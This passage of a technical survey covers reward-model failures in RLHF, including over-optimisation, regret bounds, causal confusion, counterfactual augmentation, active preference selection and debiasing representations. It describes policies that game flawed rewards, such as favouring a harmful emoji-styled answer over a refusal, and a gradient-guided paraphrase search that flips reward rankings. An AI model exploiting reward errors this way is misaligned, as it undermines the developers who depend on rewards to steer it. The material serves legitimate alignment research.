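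*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for paraphrases that flip a reward model's ranking of two responses. The procedure finds the words that most affect each score, has GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeats these steps until the ranking flips. In one pair, the better response suggested deep breathing to a person who drank to relax. After rewording, it scored below a response expressing pleasure that the person enjoyed drinking.

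The search flipped rankings for all four reward models in the study, two of them state-of-the-art. The tests include only pairs that the model first ranked correctly and the search then flipped, so they show that such paraphrases exist but not how common they are. The search also required the reward model's gradients, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses only its scores.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

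An ordinary test averages a reward model's errors over typical inputs. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that optimisation amplifies these errors, because it favours whatever the reward model overrates. The largest overestimates tend to occur where the data provide the least information.

Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 99% of responses, which resemble the training data, the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.3. For the other 1%, which are unfamiliar, it has a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero in both groups and are unrelated to the true reward.

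| Score from the reward model | Share of unfamiliar responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 59% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.1 |

As a policy shifts towards responses that the reward model scores higher, the true reward first rises and then falls, even though the reward model does not overrate unfamiliar responses on average.

The calculation uses a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If a score is the sum of a true reward $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both bell-shaped with an average of zero, the expected true reward at score $\hat x$ is

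$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

On average, the true reward is 92% of the score for a familiar response and 20% for an unfamiliar one. Gao and colleagues note that if the error variance were the same for all responses, the true reward would never fall as the score rises. They observed a fall, so their reward models must have had another kind of error. Errors that are larger on rare inputs are enough to cause such a fall.

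### Low average error does not ensure low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure the model's accuracy by its average error under the training distribution $D$, divided by the range of true rewards. They measure a policy by its regret, which is its shortfall from the best policy divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. They call $D$ safe for $\epsilon$ and $L$ if optimising any reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ produces a policy with regret below $L$.

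If $D$ gives every state and action a positive probability, it is safe for some small enough $\epsilon$. A sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $J$ is a policy's total discounted reward. The bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. The difficulty is the minimum, since the rarest action determines how accurate the reward model has to be on average.

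#### A rare, overrated response

Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and the true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. In the training data, one response in 10,000 is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the rest are refusals. A reward model scores the refusals correctly but gives the emoji answers 2 instead of 0. Its average error on this data is $2 \times 0.0001 = 0.0002$, or 0.02% of the true reward's range. The policy that maximises the learned reward always gives a harmful emoji answer, so its regret under the true reward is 1, the largest possible.

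The average error would have to be below 0.0001 to rule this out, because an error of 1 on the odd style is enough to make its reward equal the refusal's. With a single step and $L=1$, the formula guarantees safety when the average error is below about 0.00007.

In practice a developer cannot lower the error indefinitely and has to accept some level $\epsilon$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, Fluri and colleagues prove that $D$ is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and $D$ gives the states and actions that policy uses a total probability below $\epsilon$. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ such high-regret policies that share no states and actions, every distribution is unsafe, because the probabilities add up to one and cannot cover them all. With an error of 1%, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer would make every distribution unsafe.

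#### What regularisation changes

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving to rare responses. In the example, the optimal penalised policy multiplies the odds of the odd style by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is its reward lead over the refusal. With $g = 1$, the harmful answer appears 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

A larger reward error can cancel the effect of the stronger penalty. If the reward model gives the odd style 3 instead of 2, the harmful answer again appears 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$, and the average error is still only 0.0003. A response with probability $p$ needs a reward lead of roughly $\beta\log(1/p)$ over the refusal to become as likely. Making the response a hundred times rarer raises the necessary lead by 0.92 points at this $\beta$, but divides its weight in the average error by a hundred.

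Fluri and colleagues prove that if $D$ covers everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, a small enough error guarantees that training will lower the regret. But they also prove that for a fixed error, reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty is unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability. Language models give tiny probabilities to an enormous number of responses, so this condition is probably common.

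The theorems concern the worst reward model within the allowed error. They don't show how likely ordinary training is to produce that model, and Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case.

### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure how quickly true reward falls behind, Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a large reward model, the gold model. It labelled comparisons for smaller proxy models, and its scores counted as the true reward. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

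$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results of an experiment with $n = 60{,}000$.

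Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance from the initial policy. In this setup, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward at a given KL distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

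Methods without a separate reward model show a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when performance is measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in this rate and may have made it worse.

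#### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

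$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other response. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget would leave some information unused and a larger one would risk over-optimisation.

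Tests of the rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Plain $\log M$ fits almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. The theory also assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third that resembles them. Neural reward models generalise between responses, so the good fit does not show that the theory's explanation is right.

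#### Following what a policy learns

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) examined which features a policy picks up. After about 600 steps of training against a proxy, a typical response had about 16 headers and bold phrases and about 15 list markers. The proxy's standardised score was then about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the score from stronger judges. Deleting only the formatting lowered the proxy's score by 0.49 standard deviations.

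When developers edit a reward model to fix such a problem, each feature of the policy's responses changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured among responses to the same prompt. For example, if an edit happens to favour the longer of the responses that the policy now writes, the policy will write longer ones. Wang and colleagues used this relation to forecast the changes before 54 training runs. The forecasts explained 82% of the changes after 200 steps, excluding two of the eight edits, under which response length grew out of control.

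Forecasting the gap between the proxy's score and the judges' score was harder. The forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed. The forecast still held for upgrades made by ordinary means. The reversal was linked to how far the policy had moved from the responses used to make the forecast. A check on a policy's current outputs can therefore become outdated within the same training run.

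### Causal confusion and retraining in control tasks

Simulated control tasks have a known true reward, so researchers can measure these failures without a gold model. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on features that correlate with preferences but don't cause them. Irrelevant input features, noisy preferences and hidden parts of the state all made it worse. Agents that optimised the learned rewards moved away from the training data, towards behaviour with a high learned reward and a low true one.

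*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the video game CoinRun to illustrate the problem. When the coin is always at the right end of the level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same behaviour, and agents may learn either. More play on such levels could not distinguish the two goals, but a few levels with the coin elsewhere would.

A policy that performs well does not prove that its reward function is good. In many control experiments, researchers train the reward model and the policy together and report only how well that policy performs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) instead used the finished reward function to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent sometimes failed, and how badly it failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in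 its data. A plausible explanation is that the reward model learned to correct the first agent's mistakes, while a new agent makes different ones.

Such failures do not always occur. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the test with hand-written rewards plus a correction learned from preferences. New agents with different seeds generally learned well from these rewards, even with longer training. The paper still advises training a new agent for the same number of steps as in the repair, because a reward that works for one length of training may not work for a longer one.

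### Wrong labels or an underspecified reward

A reward model may rank a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one because its annotators preferred such answers, or because its training data included no such pairs. More comparisons from the same annotators would fix the second problem but reinforce the first.

The most direct test is to show the disputed pair to several of the original annotators, with the original instructions. If they also choose the long, wrong answer, the labels are at fault, and the developer needs better instructions or annotators who can check the facts. If they choose the correct answer, the reward model has generalised badly. Retraining with other seeds and base models then helps narrow down the cause.

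| Cause | Original annotators on the disputed pair | Retrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong labels | Agree with the reward model | Mostly agree with one another |
| Underspecification that seeds reveal | Disagree with the reward model | Disagree with one another |
| A preference inherited from the base model | Disagree with the reward model | Agree until the base model changes |

Without the annotators' answers, agreement among the reward models in an ensemble is weak evidence that they are correct. Formenti and colleagues note that the models may all agree on an incorrect preference, or may disagree while their average is right.

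Random mistakes in the labels are less serious than consistent ones because they partly cancel out across many comparisons, whereas the reward model learns consistent mistakes. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the peak reward still grew at about the same rate with more data.

Both causes can be present at once. In the experiment with harmful advice, the preference for harmful medical answers came directly from the labels, but the preference for harmful advice about home repairs did not, because the training data contained no comparisons on that subject.

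## Choosing data that separate the candidate rewards

More comparisons can correct a reward model's error when it comes from underspecification rather than wrong labels, but most would not help. A new comparison narrows the choice only if the rewards that fit the existing data predict different results for it. In the correctness-and-length example, the training pairs fix only the sum of the two weights, $a+b=4$. The table gives the probability that the first response wins under three rewards that satisfy this condition.

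| First response against second | $b=4$, $a=0$ | $b=2$, $a=2$ | $b=0$, $a=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long against wrong and short | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correct and short against wrong and long | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Correct and long against wrong and long | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Correct and short against correct and long | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A million more comparisons like those in the first row would not rule out any of the three candidates. Comparisons like those in any other row would separate them, and those in the second row would do so fastest because the candidates' predictions differ most there. Inverse reinforcement learning can apply the same principle by choosing environments that rule out the most candidates.

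### One added comparison

Suppose the hidden representation stores length at scale $k$, and annotators prefer a short, correct response to a long, wrong one. The old pairs have the difference vector $(1, k)$ and the new pair has $(1, -k)$, so the maximum-margin head is the shortest $w$ that satisfies

$$w_1 + k\,w_2 \ge 1, \qquad w_1 - k\,w_2 \ge 1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_1 \ge 1$. The head $(1, 0)$ satisfies both, and no head with a smaller norm does. The reward therefore depends only on correctness, however length is scaled. Without the new pair, that scale determines which of these two responses scores higher.

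This result describes the limit of very long training. With $k=2$ and one new pair among 999 old ones, gradient descent from zero at first makes the model more wrong about the new pair, because the old pairs supply nearly all the gradient. The error starts to shrink only when the reward gap on the old pairs reaches about 6. If 50 of the 1,000 pairs are new, the error starts to shrink at a gap of about 2.6, so a developer who trains for one pass over the data needs more than one counterexample.

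A reward fitted to a single comparison also depends heavily on that comparison's label. If the annotator chose the long, wrong response by mistake, the solution would be $(0, 1/k)$, which rewards only length.

### Training candidates to disagree

In practice, nobody hands the developer a list of the competing features. Retraining with new seeds may not reveal them either, since the copies often share a mistake. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method that trains the candidates to differ. One network computes a shared representation, and several heads make separate predictions from it. All the heads must fit the labelled data, but their predictions on unlabelled data from the setting of use, the target data, should be statistically independent. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $f_i$, training minimises

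$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which is zero when one prediction carries no information about the other. The third term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so a head can't become independent by giving the same answer every time.

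Independence is a better goal than disagreement. Two heads that always give opposite answers still use the same feature. If both answers are equally common, their mutual information is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, as high as for two heads that always agree. A head that follows correctness and another that follows length have zero mutual information on target pairs where the two features vary independently.

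The developer then labels the few target inputs on which the heads differ most and keeps the most accurate head. In the earlier example, a head that rewards correctness and one that rewards a confident tone would disagree on 2% of pairs. Annotators choose the correct response only 75% of the time, but labels for 16 of those pairs would still identify the right head about 98% of the time. A developer who labelled pairs at random would need to label about 800 to find 16 on which the heads disagree.

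#### Results with classifiers

Lee and colleagues tested image and text classifiers, not reward models. In one dataset, every waterbird in the training photographs had water behind it and every landbird had land, so the background perfectly predicted the label. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With two heads and 16 labels, their method reached 82.4%. Two independently trained networks reached only 36.0% with the same selection step, presumably because both relied on the background. On tumour images from a new hospital, the method scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

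The results on photographs of celebrities were weaker. Accuracy on the worst group was 55%. Another method reached 81% when it used labels for the spurious feature to tune its settings, but only 41% without them.

The method doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious feature in advance. It roughly doubles the computation per training step and requires a few labels and a set of unlabelled inputs. Those inputs must include cases where the competing features predict different labels, because otherwise heads that fit the labelled data will also agree on the target data.

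One of the heads must also have learned the right feature. Teney and colleagues point out that methods limited to two models would miss some of the cues in a dataset that has four, and their experiments suggest that real images contain many more. Lee and colleagues' method allows any number of heads, but most of their experiments used two. If one head has learned to reward length and the other tone, using labels to choose between them will only identify the better of two wrong rewards. A developer might notice this because even the best head would agree with the annotators much less often than the annotators agree with one another.

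### Rewriting responses to change one feature

Developers can make informative pairs instead of searching for them. In counterfactual augmentation, they change one attribute of a response and try to keep the rest the same, so that the two versions differ mainly in that attribute.

The simplest edit is a deletion. Wang and colleagues made pairs of responses by copying a response and deleting one of four features: headers and bold phrases, list markers, the closing summary, or the list of resources. They added about 600 pairs per feature to a reward model's 3,000 ordinary comparisons. By changing only the labels on these pairs, they could raise or lower the reward for a feature.

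The edits moved the reward for list markers by 0.73 to 0.99 standard deviations on ordinary responses, but by only 0.20 to 0.49 on responses from policies that had already trained against the original reward model. The edits to headers kept more of their effect. A correction that looks sufficient on ordinary text may therefore be too weak for the text that optimisation produces.

Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. Under two edits that lowered the reward for headers and raised it for closing summaries, 48% and 30% of the policy's responses hit the length limit. Deletion itself takes little effort, but someone has to name the feature and write a rule to find it, which is easy for a header but hard for a confident tone.

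#### Five named features

Language models can make subtler edits. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. To measure a feature's effect, they had a language model rewrite a response to strengthen the feature and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would also pick up side effects of rewriting. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of such pairs.

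To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The original label should still hold because the rejected response was already worse and has now gained a fault. In the example, this pairs a short, correct response with a long, wrong one, which is the comparison the training data lacked.

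| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, while the average RewardBench score barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the fix, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. Every added pair has the feature in the rejected response, so training lowers the feature's reward even when it was already about right. If fine-tuning used only such pairs, the maximum-margin head in the example would be $(1,-k)/(1+k^2)$, which penalises length. The method therefore requires someone to name the feature and know how much people like it.

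### Augmentation without naming the spurious feature

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use the prompt so that they don't have to name spurious features. They prove that if quality and a spurious feature are perfectly correlated, preference labels cannot determine whether the feature matters, which is the same problem as $a+b=4$. They solve this by reusing responses with other prompts. A response written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt, and two responses written for different prompts count as a tie. One of the tied responses may be much longer, but neither answers the prompt, so length should not increase the reward.

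This method needs no annotators or rewriting, but it produces 14 new examples for every original one. Liu and colleagues sampled half of the new examples and kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted badly. Even so, the training set grew from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on its reasoning section fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 responses, the average length of the chosen response fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. Leaving out the ties made little difference to policies trained with the reward model, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the pairs with an off-topic loser.

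Swapping prompts can expose only features that are still present after the swap. A response that flatters the user's opinion no longer does so under an unrelated prompt, so a tie under that prompt gives no information about whether the reward model favors flattery.

#### Naming what makes a response good

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. Its method, Crome, has a language model list these attributes, then rewrite weak responses to improve one and strong responses to damage one. In the example, a perfect rewrite would pair a long, correct response with a long, wrong one. This gives the constraint $w_1 \ge 1$, so the maximum-margin head is again $(1,0)$.

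Real rewrites change more than correctness. Suppose that correcting a response also lengthens it by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the usual difference between long and short. The rewritten pair then differs by $(1, \varepsilon k)$, and the maximum-margin head points in the direction of this difference. It scores a long, wrong response $\varepsilon k^2$ times as high as a short, correct one, so with $k=2$ it still ranks the two wrongly when $\varepsilon > 1/4$.

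Srivastava and colleagues reduce this problem by also pairing the two versions with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$. Neither version answers the unrelated question, so the tie pushes the reward for the extra length towards zero.

The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models trained from Gemma 2 9B by three methods, all starting from the same preference dataset.

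| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety. A version of Crome that reads both responses together was about 7 points more accurate than the corresponding RRM model on the altered pairs of reWordBench, but it was also 5 points more accurate on the original pairs. Crome's accuracy fell 19.8% from its RewardBench score and RRM's fell 21.5%, so the gain in robustness was small.

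Crome needs several language model calls for each original comparison. It doesn't require a list of spurious features, but it relies on the language model to list the good ones, and it creates no pairs targeting an attribute missing from that list. If the language model can't recognise a factual error, its "improved" response may contain one. Srivastava and colleagues also leave open how well the method handles spurious features very different from those in the augmented data.

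### Asking annotators about uncertain pairs

Active selection chooses which pairs of existing responses to label. Whether the labels separate the candidates depends on the selection rule. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several rules. They trained a set of small heads on a frozen language model and used the mean of the heads' scores as the estimated reward and their standard deviation as its uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a rule picked two of them, and another language model judged the pair.

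A rule called InfoMax picks the pair of responses whose preference probability has the widest plausible range. Another rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible probability of being preferred.

These rules can choose very different pairs. Suppose the heads are the three rewards in the first table of this section, and scores within one standard deviation of the average count as plausible. The probability that the short, correct response beats the long, wrong one then ranges from 0.04 to 0.96, so InfoMax picks that pair. All three heads give the long, correct response a 98% chance of beating the short, wrong one, so DeltaUCB picks that pair, even though comparing them only repeats information already in the training data.

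In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, however, DeltaUCB and a similar rule produced better datasets than InfoMax. They matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels, probably because pairs with a large difference in quality give a clear training signal. That is a different benefit from resolving an ambiguity. Average benchmark scores also measure disambiguation poorly, because the right and wrong rewards can score almost equally well, as in the confident-tone example.

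*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes asking about pairs with nearly equal rewards and proves a bound on the number of labels needed. If the current reward model weights correctness and length equally, the short, correct response and the long, wrong one have tied scores, so the rule selects them. But a model that rewards only length scores them four points apart, so the rule would skip the comparison that could correct that model.

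#### Comparisons with random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection while training language models with DPO on their own current responses. The selection rule chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then response pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

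Active selection did prevent some training runs from collapsing. When Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless using one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but did not fall with active selection. The study tested one selection rule on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Because that rule favours pairs with a large reward gap, the study is weak evidence against selecting pairs on which candidate rewards disagree.

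*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested selecting data on which candidate rewards disagree, using simulated control tasks. With labels computed from the true reward, the paper's own method matched or beat the alternatives in most of 12 tasks, but failures in two tasks made its overall results look worse than those of random selection. With labels from crowd workers, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. Part of the reason may be that these labels came from many annotators with different standards, whereas the paper's method assumes a single annotator.

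Selection by disagreement also fails when all the candidates share an error, such as a preference for length inherited from the same representation. The estimated uncertainty would then be low for pairs they all rank wrongly, so a rule like InfoMax would seldom select them. Melikidze and colleagues' heads share one frozen language model, which makes such errors more likely. Using candidates built on different base models would help, as would sending annotators some random pairs. But if only 2% of pairs reveal the error, a random sample of 100 will contain about two.

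## Recovering the factors behind preferences before fitting the reward

If a representation contains no information about length, a reward model built on it cannot reward length, whatever comparisons it is trained on. Some researchers therefore change the representation before they fit the reward. They assume that a limited number of hidden factors generate each text. People care about some of these factors, such as correctness, while others, such as length or flattery, are spurious. The researchers first recover the factors people care about from the text, then fit a Bradley-Terry reward to those factors alone.

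The first stage faces the central problem of nonlinear ICA, which is that independence alone does not determine the hidden factors. But a reward model doesn't need each factor separately. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) aim only to recover the wanted factors as a group. They call this group, $Z_C$, subspace identifiable if the learned representation $\hat Z_C$ is an invertible function of $Z_C$. If the wanted factors are correctness and relevance, the learned coordinates may be their sum and difference, or some nonlinear blend, because a flexible reward network can undo the blend. The coordinates must not depend on unwanted factors such as length.

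### Using an observed stand-in

The first theorem requires an observed proxy $S$ for the spurious factors, such as word count. An invertible function $g$ maps the factors $Z$ to a text $T$, which includes the prompt and response. The wanted factors $Z_C$ are the largest set of factors independent of $S$, and the spurious factors $Z_S$ are the rest. Unlike ICA, the theorem allows the factors to depend on one another.

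The learner fits a model of the same form, which must reproduce the distribution of texts for every value of $S$ while keeping $\hat Z_C$ independent of $S$. The theorem also assumes enough variability, meaning that any set of factor values for which membership depends partly on the spurious factors, such as "correct and long", must differ in probability between at least two values of $S$.

The proof is by contradiction. Since $\hat Z_C$ is independent of $S$, the probability that it falls in a given region is the same for every value of $S$. If $\hat Z_C$ depended on a spurious factor, then for some region, whether a text's $\hat Z_C$ fell inside would depend on that factor. By the variability assumption, the region's probability would then change with $S$, contradicting independence. So $\hat Z_C$ depends only on the wanted factors, and because the whole model is invertible, it keeps all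 their information.

The argument builds on *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* by Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), who wanted to transfer a classifier from labelled datasets to an unlabelled one. They first recover each changing factor individually. To do this they assume, as is usual in nonlinear ICA, that the factors are independent within each dataset and that there are $2n_s+1$ sufficiently different datasets for $n_s$ changing factors. Ng and colleagues skip this step, and their theorem requires at least two values of $S$.

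#### How much the variability condition demands

Two values of $S$ are rarely enough to satisfy the condition as written. Suppose $S$ is either "short" or "long", and the spurious factor is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for short responses and 1 for long ones. The factor then lies between 0 and 1 in 34% of both short and long responses. The condition fails because this range depends only on the spurious factor and its probability does not change with $S$. Some such set exists for any continuous spurious factor when $S$ has only two values.

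Recovery is sometimes, but not always, possible when a condition fails. Suppose correctness and relevance are independent standard Gaussians at every length. A learner could rotate the two by an angle that grows with length, from 0 degrees for the shortest responses to 90 degrees for the longest. The rotated factors would still be independent standard Gaussians at every length, so they would fit the data perfectly and be independent of $S$, however many values $S$ takes. But a reward based on the first rotated factor would reward correctness in short responses and relevance in long ones. The average reward would not depend on length, but padding a particular response could change its score.

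#### When the wanted factors go with the stand-in

The definition of $Z_C$ creates a more practical difficulty. In the correctness-and-length example, every correct response in the training pairs is long, so correctness depends on $S$. It therefore counts as spurious and disappears from the representation along with length.

If the wanted factors are independent of length and annotators judge by those factors alone, length cannot predict their choices. The theorem therefore applies to datasets in which annotators favour length itself, but not to those in which good responses merely happen to be long, as with the spurious features in the earlier examples.

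But the first stage uses no preference labels, so a developer could learn the factors from a different set of texts. For example, the developer could ask a language model for answers of randomly assigned lengths. This would weaken the link between length and correctness, as long as the assigned length does not affect how often the model is right.

### Learning from annotators who differ

Ng and colleagues' second theorem needs no stand-in. It uses several annotators, each of whom cares about a different subset of the factors. Annotator $k$ has the reward

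$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the set of factors that matter to that annotator, $W^{(k)}$ contains their weights and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The theorem recovers the factors that all the annotators share, again as a group and up to an invertible transformation.

In the paper's example, the first annotator's reward depends on factors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's on factors 3, 4 and 5. For instance, factors 1 and 2 could be length and flattery, the shared factors 3 and 4 correctness and relevance, and factor 5 jargon. The learner searches for a representation that fits both rewards without making either depend on more factors than it truly does.

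Suppose we replace correctness with the sum of correctness and jargon. The first annotator doesn't care about jargon, so the formula for that annotator's reward has to subtract it, which raises the number of factors from four to five. Replacing correctness with correctness plus length likewise raises the number in the second annotator's reward from three to four. Replacing it with correctness plus relevance adds no factors to either reward. Correctness and relevance, the two factors the annotators share, can therefore be mixed with each other but not with any other factor.

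Two annotators would not be enough to recover the factors. A learner could treat each annotator's whole reward as a single factor, which would fit both perfectly with no factors shared between them. With five factors, the theorem requires at least five annotators whose weight vectors are linearly independent. Among annotators who care about the same factors, the weights must also vary enough that no fixed combination of them equals zero with positive probability. No finite set of annotators meets this condition if each cares about more than one factor, so the two annotators in the example are better understood as two large groups, with weights that vary within each group.

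These conditions come from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which assumes infinitely many prediction tasks. Its theorem guarantees that every factor can be recovered individually, provided that for each factor there are tasks that ignore it and together use all the others. A factor that every annotator shares violates this requirement, which is why Ng and colleagues recover only the group rather than each factor. Neither theorem requires the factors to be independent. In Lachapelle and colleagues' tests on images of simple shapes, their method still recovered strongly correlated factors, while an alternative based on linear ICA did much worse.

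#### Shared mistakes and careless annotators

According to a corollary, the shared factors are the wanted ones when every annotator cares about every wanted factor and no spurious factor influences all the annotators. If a confident tone sways every annotator, the recovered group will include it, and the theorem offers no way to tell it from correctness. This could easily happen if one language model supplies all the labels, or if annotators work from the same flawed instructions.

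A single annotator can cause the opposite failure. If one ignores relevance, it is no longer shared by all annotators, and if another judges by length alone, correctness is no longer shared either. A practical version would have to tolerate such exceptions.

The proof also assumes that the learner is given the number of factors each annotator uses, the number they all share, and a noisy reward for each response. Real annotators supply comparisons, which don't determine the constant $C(x)$ that can be added to the rewards for each prompt. Still, the theorem uses information that ordinary reward modelling discards by pooling everyone's choices and treating their disagreements as noise.

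### From the first theorem to a trained model

Ng and colleagues built and tested a method for the case with a stand-in, and did not test the second theorem. Their first stage is a variational autoencoder. The language model BERT reads the text, and two small networks convert its output into estimates of $\hat Z_C$ and $\hat Z_S$. A third small network passes these to GPT-2, which tries to reproduce the text. Training minimises

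$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T \mid \hat Z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\hat Z \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z \mid S)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S)\big],$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 3$ in the text experiments. The first two terms are those of the identifiable variational autoencoder, for reconstruction and closeness to a prior, but only the spurious factors' part of the prior may change with $S$. The third uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, to remove information about $S$ from $\hat Z_C$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the first two terms would suffice, but Ng and colleagues found that the third helps on limited data. The second stage trains a two-layer reward network on $\hat Z_C$.

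The test used synthetic data with a binary $S$ and 20,000 samples for each value. Predicting the true wanted factors from the recovered ones, and vice versa, gave an average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

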